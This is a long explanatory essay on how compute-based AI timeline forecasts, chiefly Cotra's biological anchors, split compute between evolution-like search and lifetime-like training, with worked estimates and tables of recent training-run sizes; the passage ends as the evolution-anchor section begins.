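# Splitting compute between outer-loop search and inner-loop training in AI timeline estimates

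## What a compute-based forecast adds up

A compute-based forecast predicts when an AI system of some stated ability could be built by estimating how many arithmetic operations it would take to build and when anyone could afford that many. Part of the appeal is that computation has an agreed unit, unlike "data" and "algorithms". Epoch AI, a research group that follows trends in the field, makes this point in a 2022 summary of one such forecast. It adds that the computation going into AI models had grown ten-billion-fold since 2010, compared with a 44-fold gain in the efficiency of algorithms since 2012.

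The awkward part of a compute-based forecast is deciding whether to count only the run that trains the finished system or also the search that found a design worth training. In the forecast that Epoch AI summarised, counting the whole search raises the compute estimate by a factor of about ten trillion.

### Units and training runs

Compute-based forecasts count floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP/s is the number of operations per second. Forecasters write these quantities in scientific notation, where 1e24 is a 1 followed by 24 zeros and 3e24 is three times that. To multiply powers of ten, one adds the exponents (1e15 × 1e9 = 1e24), and to divide them, one subtracts. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. The numbers 1e28 and 1e31 look similar but differ by three orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1,000.

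Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In a training run, a computer feeds the network one example after another, checks each output against a target, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the output. A forward pass, one trip of data through the network, takes a roughly constant number of FLOP per parameter. A bigger network therefore takes more compute per example, and it also needs more examples, so training compute grows faster than network size. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives about 1e23 FLOP for GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, and Epoch AI gives about 2.5e24 for Google's PaLM of 2022.

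### The breeder and the trainer

Suppose a farmer wants a dog that can herd sheep. Over decades, a breeder raises many litters and breeds from the pups that take to herding. A trainer then teaches one pup of the breed its commands in a few months. The farmer could count only the trainer's months as the effort needed to produce the dog, or could also include the work of raising all the breeder's dogs.

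With sheepdogs, the breeder's work is the outer loop and the trainer's is the inner loop. The breeder has to raise each pup and try it on sheep to judge it, so each turn of the outer loop contains many complete inner loops. The compute for the outer loop is roughly the number of candidates times the compute for trying one, which is why it can grow so large.

In biology, natural selection acted on genomes over hundreds of millions of years, as animals grew up, learned, and reproduced or failed to. A child born at the end of that process learns to talk and reason within a single life. *Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* estimates the compute for these two processes separately. One estimate covers what a brain needs to reach adult ability once it has its genome, and the other covers all the brains that lived before evolution produced that genome.

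In machine learning, the outer loop is the search for a good architecture, learning algorithm and settings, and the computation it uses is search compute. The inner loop is the training run that produces one model's parameters, and it uses training compute. Human researchers do most of the searching, through experiments and reasoning, and a large part of the dispute is how far this lets them avoid repeating evolution's search.

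### Requirement and budget

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft written at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Cotra (2020) asked when an AI project might first be able to afford the computation to train a transformative model. Transformative AI (TAI) is AI whose effect on the world would be at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. In economic terms, she meant a jump in world growth from about 3% a year to about 30%.

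Her method has two halves. The first estimates how much computation the training run would need if researchers had only the architectures and algorithms of 2020. This assumption is artificial, but it lets her deal with progress separately. Since nobody had built such a model, she turned to the human brain, the one object known to have the right abilities, and asked how much computation had gone into "training" it. That question has several defensible answers, and she worked out six, which she called biological anchors. She turned each into a probability distribution over FLOP, then combined the distributions, weighting them by how plausible she found each anchor.

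The second half asks what a project could buy. Here Cotra extrapolated three trends, which Epoch AI sets out as follows:

- Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, up to a ceiling of 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.
- The price of computation halves about every two and a half years and levels off after a millionfold fall.
- Algorithmic progress halves the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, with a ceiling that depends on the anchor.

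The first two trends enlarge the budget and the third shrinks the requirement. While all three continue at their full rates, the gap between budget and requirement narrows by about one order of magnitude every two and a half years. The probability that a project can afford a transformative model in a given year is the share of the requirement distribution that lies below that year's budget. Epoch AI reports the results as about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. Astral Codex Ten has since judged a date in the 2050s no longer plausible.

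A compute-based forecast assumes that computation is the bottleneck. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary for lay readers, notes that a project must also hire researchers, run experiments, and find some way of giving the system a huge number of tries at the tasks that matter. These requirements could delay transformative AI beyond the forecast date. But training one enormous model is a brute-force route, and Epoch AI suggests reading the date it yields as a soft upper bound, since somebody may find a more efficient route.

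### The neural network anchors

Three of the six anchors carry 65% of the weight between them, and they correspond to no biological process. They take the brain's speed as a guide to the model's speed and get everything else from machine learning. The formula is

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the compute a model uses per subjective second, measured in FLOP. A subjective second is the time the model takes to process as much data as a human processes in one second, which for a language model is three or four words. Cotra's central estimate for the brain was 1e15 FLOP/s. She guessed that a model built with 2020 methods would need ten times as much, so F is about 1e16.

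P is the number of parameters. Typical networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter on each forward pass. She expected a transformative model to need between one pass every ten seconds and ten passes a second, a range suggested by rough comparisons with how often synapses fire (0.1 to 2 times a second), how fast people speak and read (a few words a second), and how fast they react (a quarter of a second, or a tenth for a fighter pilot). Multiplying these figures out gives a model of 1e13 to 1e17 parameters. She centred her estimate on 3e14, a little below the number of synapses in a human brain.

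A model with P parameters must see K × P^α data points. Cotra fitted this formula to existing training runs and used an α of about 0.8 and a K of about 1,700, so the data requirement grows somewhat more slowly than the model.

H is the effective horizon length, or how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. It may be a second or so for predicting the next word, and it could be years for running a company. Each data point takes F × H compute, so the compute per data point grows in proportion to how slow the feedback is.

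For example, suppose the task is to learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person can. People need hours for that, so Cotra set H at one subjective hour. She assumed a model between a bee and a mouse in size, with 3e9 parameters and a speed of 1e11 FLOP per subjective second. Under the scaling rule, training would take about 65 billion separate hours of play, or 2e25 FLOP in total. At 1e17 FLOP per dollar, which she considered optimistic for 2020, the run would cost $200 million. She was not surprised that nobody had done it.

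For the transformative model, F and P already have values, so only H remains to be estimated. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one subjective second to several subjective years was plausible. She divided this range into three equal parts on a logarithmic scale. The short horizon runs from 1 second to about 17 minutes, with a median of 32 seconds. The medium horizon runs to about 12 days, with a median of about 9 hours, and the long horizon runs to 32 years, with a median of one year. Multiplying her central values gives more FLOP than her reported medians, about twice as much for the long horizon and twenty times as much for the short, because she multiplied whole distributions rather than single numbers. The estimates are accurate to about an order of magnitude at best.

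Evolution enters the calculation again through H. Cotra argued that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does. Standard training is far less efficient. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, played for 400,000 subjective years, while a human professional needs a few. She doubted that researchers could write a better learning rule by hand, and expected them to resort to meta-learning, which means training a model until it becomes good at learning by itself. Natural selection seems to have done something similar to animals, with feedback once per generation. If it takes a generation to find out which of two brains learns better, it might take months or years of subjective time to find out which of two models does.

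She distinguished this from the claim that training would take as much compute as evolution did, and gave several reasons why H might be far shorter. Human raters can reward a good move long before its consequences arrive. Long decisions may break down into short reasoning steps that a model can practise with little compute. Some long-horizon skills may also be simple enough to learn from a few examples. OpenAI's Dota 2 program played well with a horizon of about two minutes, although a match lasts around twenty, largely because its excellent reflexes made up for mediocre strategy.

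How to balance these considerations is close to a matter of taste. In Cotra's toy model, a fraction q of the training data goes to the skills with the shortest horizon, the same fraction of the remainder goes to the next shortest, and so on, up to a billion seconds. With q at 0.8, the effective horizon is 15 subjective minutes. With q at 0.2, it is 4.4 subjective years, and training takes five orders of magnitude more compute. Karnofsky reports that the technical reviewers found this the most contentious part of the analysis. He thinks it errs towards overestimating the compute needed for training.

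### Six anchors side by side

The other three anchors are summarized below, with medians and weights from the third part of Cotra's report. Each weight is her probability that the smallest sufficient amount of computation is close to that anchor's estimate.

| Anchor | What the estimate rests on | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One human brain's computation from birth to age 32, with an allowance for less efficient machines | 1e28 | 5% |
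| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-like speed, parameters in the usual proportion, seconds to minutes per data point | 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-like speed, as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, years per data point | 3e33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | As for the short horizon, with minutes to days per data point | 3e34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | As for the short horizon, with weeks to decades per data point | 1e38 | 15% |
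| Evolution | The computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% |
| None of these | The requirement exceeds all six | – | 10% |

Epoch AI's summary has slightly different figures, with medians of about 1e32 for the short horizon, 1e37 for the long and 1e33 for the genome, and weights of 15% on the short horizon and 20% on the long. These differences don't affect the argument about search.

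The weights reflect judgement more than measurement, as Cotra admitted. She treated the long-horizon network as a cautious default and gave an 80% chance that its compute requirement, or a smaller one, would be enough, though she could see how someone might say a third. She also reduced the probability on any amount of compute that companies could already afford, reasoning that if it were enough, somebody would have built transformative AI. That correction alone moved the lifetime median from 1e27 to 1e28. For the last row, where even evolution's total is not enough, she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century.

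The highest and lowest anchors, evolution and lifetime, are both meant to measure the compute it took to produce a capable adult human brain, yet they differ by thirteen orders of magnitude. The unadjusted gap is seventeen orders, from about 1e24 FLOP for one brain growing up to 1e41 for evolution. Cotra's adjustments for machines being less efficient than brains and for evidence from the market reduced it to thirteen. The evolution anchor counts the computation of every animal nervous system for as long as neurons have existed, while the lifetime anchor, as Epoch AI points out, counts 32 years of one person out of the roughly 100 billion who have ever lived.

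Nearly all of that gap is outer-loop compute. The lifetime anchor leaves out the compute evolution used to design the brain, on the assumption that researchers have, or will soon have, learning methods not hopelessly worse than those a child is born with. The evolution anchor counts all of it, on the assumption that human ingenuity has done very little to shorten a search that began with a few dozen randomly connected nerve cells. The long-horizon and genome anchors fall in between, since both assume slow feedback like evolution's but use modern training methods for the search. At two and a half years per order of magnitude, using the evolution anchor instead of the lifetime anchor makes the forecast more than three decades later, and later still once the trends in spending, prices and algorithms begin to flatten.

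## Deciding what counts as search and what counts as training

Evolution and a single human lifetime differ by seventeen orders of magnitude in raw compute, so a forecaster has to decide which parts of AI development correspond to evolution and which to a lifetime. This is harder for a language model than for a sheepdog, whose breeder and trainer are different people working at different times. Building and using a language model involves three nested loops, at least two of which look somewhat like evolution.

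### Three nested loops

The outermost loop is research. It produces a program that fixes the architecture, the learning algorithm and the hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training starts, such as the number of layers.

The middle loop is the training run, in which a procedure called gradient descent adjusts the model's parameters. A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text, which is called pretraining. Then, in reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and gradient descent strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. This loop produces the weights, which are the final values of the parameters.

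The innermost loop runs while somebody is using the model. The weights no longer change, but the model can still learn from its context (the request and any other text it is working on), which researchers call in-context learning. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave an example to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Around the time of GPT-2, he would give a model a list of house prices and floor areas, and it would continue the pattern by doing a rough linear regression, although it had never seen that list before.

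People disagree about which of these loops corresponds to evolution and which to a lifetime.

### The training run as evolution

Cotra compared gradient descent to natural selection, and what a model learns in its context to what an animal learns in its lifetime. She thought developers would need this kind of meta-learning because ordinary training is so inefficient. She suggested that people learn faster because they can reason about what a piece of information implies, while gradient descent applies the same kind of update to every data point.

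She also sketched what such a training run might look like. Several copies of an agent would compete and cooperate in rich simulated worlds, in episodes lasting several subjective years, and training would favour whatever did well over a whole episode. Alternatively, a model might spend subjective years on a theorem or a novel before a human overseer judged the result.

Each episode is something like a lifetime. In her formula for training compute, F × H × K × P^α, F × H is the compute for one episode and K × P^α is the number of episodes. With her central values and a horizon of one year, an episode takes about 3e23 FLOP, and training needs about 6.5e14 episodes. In this picture, the evolutionary search takes place inside the training run, which is why the run needs so much compute.

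The evidence for this was thin when she wrote. Meta-learning had achieved limited success, and most of the tasks GPT-3 could learn from its context were ones a person could do in under a minute.

### Researchers as evolution

Steven Byrnes, who works on brain-like AI, thinks this puts evolution in the wrong loop. Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, is concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can learn and reason about any subject as people do. He breaks the evolution analogy into three claims:

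- An automated outer algorithm searches for an inner one.
- The outer algorithm does most of the real design work, and the programmers don't understand what it has found.
- The inner algorithm, running alone, is the AGI.

He finds any two of these plausible together but not all three. In his preferred analogy, the genome corresponds to source code, evolution to engineers, and a lifetime to a training run.

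| In biology | Training run as evolution (Cotra) | Researchers as evolution (Byrnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | Engineers writing and revising code |
| Genome | The model's weights | The code and its hyperparameters |
| One lifetime of learning | One episode within the training run | One complete training run |
| Adult brain | The model after learning from its context | The trained model |

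Some of his reasons are historical. The Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds but did not run generations of automated search over wing shapes, and people invented every well-known learning algorithm. He also argues that this should continue, because automated search suits programs that take little compute to run and are too complicated to write by hand, such as image classifiers. Learning algorithms, by contrast, can take weeks to run on a supercomputer and rest on a few simple principles.

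Time also limits an automated search that has to run each candidate learner from scratch until the learner understands the world. Byrnes expects one such run to take at least weeks or months, so a search lasting a few years would get only dozens of bits of feedback. That is enough to tune a few settings but far too little to invent a learning algorithm. In practice, programmers would inspect each result, form a hypothesis and change the code.

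Cotra assumed a far shorter wait. She thought the model might get through a few subjective years of experience in a few hours of real time, which would mean running it thousands of times faster than a person thinks. Much of the disagreement depends on whether a model that large can run that fast.

Byrnes made the same complaint to Cotra in comments on her draft. She had matched a lifetime to roughly one play of a video game during training, and he thought it should match the whole training run. On his view, the question is how many full runs researchers need to get the settings right. He guessed 10 to 100, "not based on anything in particular", and noted that for the biggest projects people tune on smaller models and think hard, because they can't afford to repeat the big run. He believed that OpenAI had trained the largest GPT-3 only once. Another reader pointed out that his guess is only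 one or two orders of magnitude above the lifetime anchor, which Cotra gave a 5% weight. Estimating by eye from her charts, this reader put the 50% date at about 2035 with her other assumptions unchanged.

Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) is about whether AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead, but its description of evolution is also relevant to compute estimates. A brain that updates twice a second for twenty years makes about 1.2 billion updates. Then the animal dies, its learning is lost, and the genome changes slightly. No developer would train a model that way, because the known route to a capable model that uses the least compute is one big run, with small models used beforehand to tune the process. Pope doubted that all the tuning behind GPT-4 used as much compute as its final run. That is his impression, not a figure from OpenAI, and it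 leaves out earlier research that GPT-4 built on.

Several of Byrnes's readers objected that GPT-3 was already a counterexample to his rule. He had described a learning algorithm as something that can read a book and understand the subject better afterward. GPT-3 can read a thousand-word article and answer questions about it, using a procedure that no human wrote. Byrnes conceded that gradient descent had found a kind of learning algorithm, but doubted that this kind could produce an AGI without further changes to the weights. One objector agreed that meta-learning had progressed slowly, but took this as a reason to expect such a learner to need about 1e33 operations rather than 1e28, not as a reason to think it would never happen.

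Another reader argued that reinforcement learning shapes the large-scale structure of a network roughly as evolution shaped the regions of the brain. Byrnes replied that such structure might need hundreds or a few thousand bits of design, which could come from automated search, the neuroanatomy literature or good guesses. He suspected they agreed about what would happen and differed over whether to call it evolution.

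I think each of the two pictures describes part of what a language model does. GPT-3's weights contain a great deal of knowledge, as an adult's synapses do. They also give it some ability to learn from a new text, which people seem to get largely from their genes.

### Pretraining in between

Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, came close to saying this in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 conversation with Patel. He is wary of comparing AI to animals. A zebra runs after its mother minutes after birth, an ability evolution must have built in. Nobody knows how to run evolution on a computer at that scale, so developers instead train models to imitate internet text. He calls this "crappy evolution", a practical way to reach a starting point from which reinforcement learning can work.

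Patel objected that the genome is far too small to specify every connection in the brain, so evolution must supply a method for acquiring knowledge, whereas pretraining supplies the knowledge itself. Karpathy thought this was a fair point, but answered that in pretraining the model both picks up facts and develops internal circuits for abilities such as in-context learning. He suspects that the facts get in the way, and would like to remove them and keep what he calls the "cognitive core".

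Patel also compared how much information the middle and innermost loops store per token. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so its weights hold about 0.07 bits per token. When the same model reads a token in its context, it stores about 320 kilobytes of working state, which is 35 million times as much. Karpathy compares the weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago and the context to working memory. The weights are heavily compressed, as the genome is. The 35-million-fold ratio measures storage rather than knowledge, since no single word carries 320 kilobytes of meaning.

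Amodei reached a similar position while considering why models need trillions of tokens when people learn from far fewer words. A model starts from random weights, he said, while a human brain starts with its regions already connected to the right inputs and outputs. So he placed pretraining and reinforcement learning somewhere between evolution and a person's learning on the spot. He placed in-context learning between a person's long-term and short-term learning. He didn't claim to have the full answer, and guessed that the puzzle probably doesn't matter.

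This is of limited help for a compute forecast, because neither man said where pretraining lies between one lifetime and all of evolution, a range of 1e24 to 1e41 FLOP. Karpathy's distinction between facts and circuits is more useful, because a developer might one day reuse the circuits in many models and replace the facts.

### The ledger

The rest of the calculation uses one formula for the compute charged to a single model:

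C = S/n + T

S is search compute, n is the number of models that share the results of the search, and T is training compute. C excludes compute used to run the finished model, so a lifetime's worth of learning in context counts toward C if it happens during training but not after release.

Cotra told Filan (2021) in an interview that her proxy is the cost of training a single model, so her forecast concerns T. It has no separate term for research, and how much this matters depends on the matching.

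| Matching | S | T | C when n = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run as evolution (Cotra) | Research experiments, left out | 1e38 FLOP, her long-horizon median | About 1e38 |
| Researchers as evolution, with Byrnes's guess | 10 to 100 full-sized runs | 1e28 FLOP, her lifetime median | 1e29 to 1e30 |
| Researchers as evolution, with Pope's impression of GPT-4 | No more than one full-sized run | 1e28 FLOP | At most 2e28 |
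| Pretraining in between (Karpathy, Amodei) | Research, plus any pretraining that later models reuse | The rest of the training | Anywhere from 1e24 to 1e41 |

The two middle rows apply Byrnes's and Pope's ratios to Cotra's lifetime figure, which neither Byrnes nor Pope did. Both rows are also based on the assumption that engineers can stand in for evolution, which has its own literature. If engineers can't, S could be as large as 1e41.

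When n is 1, C is the sum of S and T, so it makes no difference which one includes a given amount of compute. The choice matters once models share the search. Suppose T is 1e28 FLOP and S is a hundred runs of that size, or 1e30. A single model then takes about 1e30 FLOP, ten models take 1.1e29 each, and a hundred take 2e28 each. C cannot fall below T, however many models share the search. If evolution's 1e41 FLOP belongs in T, every model needs all of it. If it belongs in S and a thousand models share it, each model's share is 1e38, although someone has to use the full 1e41 before the first model exists.

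### Sorting the costs

Compute counts as search (S) if the laboratory can reuse its result for the next model without spending that compute again, and as training (T) if the laboratory has to spend it again. This test applies whether the laboratory calls the work an experiment or a training run.

A hyperparameter sweep trains the same kind of model many times with different settings and keeps the best. It usually belongs in S, because what developers learn from it tends to apply to later models. OpenAI's report on GPT-4, which Pope quotes, explains that extensive tuning at full size was not feasible, so the company developed methods that behave predictably across sizes. It could then predict some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute. At those ratios, a hundred trial runs would use between 1% and 10% of the final run's compute, and the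 methods would be available for the next model too. A sweep belongs in T if it chooses settings that suit only one model and developers will have to repeat it for the next.

Whether a failed run counts as search or training depends on why it failed. If a hardware fault destroys the run, its compute doesn't help with the next model and belongs in T for the model the run was meant to produce. A forecaster who looks only at successful runs will therefore set T too low. If one run in three fails just before the end, a finished model takes 1.5 runs on average. If the run failed because the design was bad, and everyone now knows to avoid that design, its compute belongs in S. Many failures will have both kinds of cause, and a forecaster can only divide their compute between S and T by judgement.

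Synthetic data is training material that a model generates, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems. If a laboratory keeps a set of solutions and trains several later models on it, the compute used to generate the set belongs in S. But much synthetic data consists of the attempts a model makes at tasks during its own reinforcement learning. The compute for those attempts belongs in T, because they suit that model at that stage of its training and its successor will have to make its own. If a laboratory trained a large model only to write data for smaller ones, all the compute used to train the large model counts as search compute for the smaller ones.

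When a base model is reused, compute that has already been used can move from T to S. Suppose a developer pretrains a base model with 1e25 FLOP and builds five products on it, each needing another 1e24. Counting all the pretraining toward the first product gives it a C of 1.1e25, while dividing the pretraining among the five gives each a C of 3e24. The same applies in Cotra's picture, where a base model that had learned how to learn could be the starting point for many others, which would then share an evolution-sized amount of compute.

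Such savings last only while developers keep building on the same base. Pope points out that developers train each new state-of-the-art model from scratch, using a multiple of the last one's compute. If that multiple is ten, all the earlier models together used about 11% as much compute as the newest, so even perfect reuse of their compute would save little.

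## Estimating training compute from one human lifetime

The lifetime anchor is the easiest of the six to work out. Cotra multiplied the speed of a human brain by the time a person takes to grow up:

1e15 FLOP/s × 1e9 seconds = 1e24 FLOP

Cotra allowed a billion seconds, or about 32 years, for an infant to reach peak productivity. Stopping at 18 would reduce the estimate by less than half, and starting at conception would barely change it. The brain's computing speed matters far more, because plausible estimates of it differ by a factor of 10,000.

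### How fast a brain runs

Brains don't perform floating-point operations, so the figure needed is the speed of a computer that could do what a brain does. Cotra took hers from a companion study at Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods:

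- Model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it can do, and count the operations.
- Take a part of the brain whose job existing programs can roughly do, such as the retina or the visual cortex, and scale up to the whole.
- Work out an upper limit from the brain's energy supply, using Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information.
- Use the rate at which parts of the brain communicate as evidence of how much they compute.

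He relied mostly on the first method, which gave a range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. A rough calculation shows why the range is so wide. The brain has 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, and each passes on a signal 0.1 to 2 times a second, which makes 1e13 to 2e15 signals a second. If reproducing the effect of one signal takes 1 to 100 operations, the total is 1e13 to 2e17 FLOP/s.

Carlsmith concluded that 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, and put the chance that a computer would need more than 1e21 FLOP/s at under 10%. He stressed that neuroscientists have reached no consensus. The 1e15 figure is an estimate of what would be enough, so a more efficient program could need much less. It also assumes that someone has the right software and that the machine has enough memory and communication bandwidth to keep its processors busy.

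Hardware available in 2020 could reach these speeds. Ten V100 chips, at about $10,000 each, would together reach 1e15 FLOP/s and take 32 years to perform a lifetime's 1e24 FLOP. Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, at 4e17 FLOP/s, would take about a month.

Running a system takes much less compute than training it, however. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 1e10 FLOP to label one picture and took about 1e19 FLOP to train. The lifetime anchor estimates training compute by assuming that one childhood's worth of experience is the right amount of training. With that assumption, his range for the brain's speed gives 1e22 to 1e26 FLOP for the lifetime, before any allowance for machines learning less efficiently than people.

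### From 1e24 to 1e28

Cotra thought 1e24 FLOP was too low even for someone who accepts the anchor, and she multiplied it by about 1,000 for four reasons.

Like AlphaStar, other existing models needed far more experience than a person gets in a lifetime. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, which would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read. Its Dota 2 program played the equivalent of 200 lifetimes. Neither was close to being transformative, and Cotra didn't expect a more capable model to need much less experience.

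Her tenfold allowance for the model's compute per subjective second amounts to roughly a hundredfold increase in training compute, because the larger model has more parameters and so is also trained on more data.

Paul Christiano, a technical adviser on the project, briefly compared some human technologies with their natural counterparts and found that the human versions tended to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run and 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. Cotra saw the brain's FLOP/s as something like the energy needed to run a technology, and the lifetime's FLOP as something like the energy needed to make it, so the larger range seemed the relevant one for the lifetime estimate.

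Finally, babies may be born with some knowledge of faces, grammar, or how objects move. Even if giving a model the same start were easy, it might take some trial and error, or the model might need extra training to catch up.

She admitted that the factor of 1,000 was somewhat arbitrary. She gave even odds that 1e27 FLOP or less would be enough, with a long tail of larger requirements.

The last adjustment, the economic one, lowers the probability of compute requirements that companies could already afford to meet. Cotra used AlphaStar as the reference point, which took about 1e23 FLOP and cost around $1 million to train. She ruled out requirements below 1e23 FLOP, left those above 1e27 unchanged, and discounted those in between on a sliding scale. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability, nearly all of it from the low end. The median of what remains is at about the 65th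 percentile of the original distribution, or roughly 1e28 FLOP. The same adjustment removed about 10% of the short-horizon network anchor's probability and barely affected the other anchors.

### Why the anchor gets 5%

The lost 30% is also evidence against the anchor as a whole, because the anchor gave that much probability to outcomes that did not happen. Cotra called this almost a factor-of-two update, although losing 30% is closer to a factor of 1.4.

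Her other objections are about how the anchor could be true. Her scaling rule for neural networks gives about 2e31 FLOP for a brain-sized model with 1e15 parameters, even if each data point lasts only one subjective second. That is three orders of magnitude above the adjusted lifetime median. For the anchor to be true, either a much smaller model must be enough, or a large one must learn from far less data than the rule predicts.

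The small model would run at perhaps 1e11 or 1e12 FLOP per subjective second, have about as many parameters, and train on data points of one to ten seconds. The same rule then gives between 1e23 and 7e25 FLOP, which fits the anchor. But this model would do a brain's work on a thousandth of a brain's compute or less, and Cotra saw no precedent for that in other technologies. The large, quick learner also seemed unlikely to her, because she knew of no way for researchers to develop it within two to five years.

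She also found the economic jump implausible. If a few more orders of magnitude of spending were enough, the value AI adds each year would go from hundreds of billions of dollars to hundreds of trillions almost at once.

### If researchers find the brain's algorithm

Most of these objections assume that the transformative model is a neural network of the kind researchers were training in 2020. They carry less weight if Byrnes is right that people will write the crucial learning algorithm themselves. For example, human learning might depend on a procedure that is very different from today's neural networks but simple enough for researchers to understand, and someone might eventually work it out.

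The economic argument then no longer holds, because no company could have bought an algorithm that nobody had found. The data argument also weakens. GPT-3 needed so much text because of how neural networks learn, and an algorithm that works like a brain's should need only about as much experience as a brain does.

The penalty for human engineering may also count the same inefficiency twice. Carlsmith's 1e15 FLOP/s is already the speed of a computer. Ten V100 chips, roughly enough to reach that speed, draw about 3 kilowatts, while a brain runs on about 20 watts, so the computer uses more than a hundred times as much power before any penalty. The right factor could even be below one, because some circuits of neurons do little more than keep up a rhythm, which a computer can produce with a single sine function instead of simulating the cells.

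The double-counting argument is good but incomplete. Carlsmith's conversion of the brain's speed into computer terms doesn't tell us how much a system learns from each operation, which was part of the reason for Cotra's penalty. The argument also doesn't account for a newborn's built-in expectations. A copied learning algorithm without them might need more experience than a child does.

Elapsed time could be a problem too. A learner that needs a billion seconds of experience in sequence takes 32 years at human speed, or about four months at a hundred times that speed. Many copies could learn different things at once and pool the results, much as neural network training averages adjustments over thousands of examples. Nobody knows how well a brain-like algorithm could do this, and some subjects have to be learned before others however many copies there are.

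The arguments for the anchor are therefore better objections to the factor of 1,000 than to the 5% weight. Cotra was estimating how much compute would be enough with the methods of 2020 and a few years of work. Someone can accept her 5% for that question and still think the brain's algorithm will take little compute once researchers have it. At her price of 1e17 FLOP per dollar, 1e24 FLOP costs $10 million, so if that view is right, compute would already be plentiful and the date would depend on when somebody finds the algorithm.

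### Today's training runs in lifetimes

Developers have since trained neural networks with about as much compute as the raw figure. In the table below, the AlphaStar figure is Cotra's and the others are Epoch AI's estimates.

| Model and developer | Final training run (FLOP) | Human lifetimes, at 1e24 FLOP each |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar, DeepMind | 1e23 | 0.1 |
| PaLM, Google | 2.5e24 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4, OpenAI | 2.1e25 | 21 |
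| GPT-4.5, OpenAI | 6.4e25 | 64 |
| Claude Opus 4, Anthropic | 1.5e26 (speculative) | 150 |
| Grok 3, xAI | 4.6e26 | 460 |
| Grok 4, xAI | 5e26 | 500 |

In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run. Companies often don't publish their training compute, and when they disclose too little, Epoch AI infers it from the model's benchmark scores. In tests on models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Errors of that size make little difference to a gap of several hundredfold.

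The largest training run may not produce the best model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, but probably more in total when experiments are included.

The raw lifetime figure is clearly too low for current methods. Developers had passed 1e24 FLOP by 2022 and have since used 500 times that much, yet world economic growth is nowhere near 30% a year. Businesses take years to adopt a technology, so a model with the necessary abilities could exist before growth speeds up. Even so, a model that learned as efficiently as a child would have stood out at the scale of PaLM.

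The adjusted median of 1e28 is still untested. Cotra stated it in terms of 2020 methods, and algorithms have improved since. At her assumed rate of algorithmic progress, Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP was worth about 2e27 in 2020 terms, which is a fifth of the adjusted median but above the 1e27 median she had before the economic adjustment. If she repeated that adjustment today, ruling out everything up to 2e27, she would remove more than half of the original distribution, and the median would rise again. If the estimate rises whenever a larger run falls short, it partly reflects which runs have failed and depends less and less on measurements of the brain.

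A training run of 1e28 FLOP may be possible soon. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) implies a capacity of about 4e26 FLOP a month. At that rate, the data center could supply the compute for a raw lifetime in under two hours and for a 1e28 FLOP run in two years. Lee expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to manage more than 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027, which would cut the two years to about two months. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the compute used to train leading language models grows fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest run would grow from Grok 4's size to 1e28 FLOP during 2027. In an older forecast, Epoch AI estimated that power supplies would allow runs of 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP by 2030.

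A company that owns the chips may not use them this way, because it also needs them to serve customers and run experiments. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that one pretraining run a hundred times larger than before would probably have used about half of OpenAI's chips for three months.

Comparing total FLOP also leaves out a large difference in how models and people learn. Meta used about 3.8e25 FLOP, or 38 lifetimes, to train the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The training text was about 15 trillion tokens, which a person would need 5,000 lifetimes to read at Cotra's reading speed. The model therefore used less than a hundredth as much compute as a brain per second of reading, but it read thousands of times more text.

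Some of that reading taught the model things no single person knows, such as dozens of languages and the contents of whole libraries. Some of it made up for a learning rule less efficient than the brain's. The rest may have gone into abilities that a baby gets from its genes, which the lifetime anchor leaves out. Nobody has measured how the compute divides among the three, so we can't use the 500-fold excess over a lifetime to estimate either the compute needed to produce the newborn brain's design or how inefficiently machines learn.

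## Estimating search compute from evolution

The lifetime anchor leaves out evolution's search for the design of a newborn's brain. Cotra estimated that search at 1e41 FLOP, the total computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons. She spent less time on this estimate than on any other anchor, and critics have since examined it closely.

### Counting worms

The estimate is a product of three numbers:

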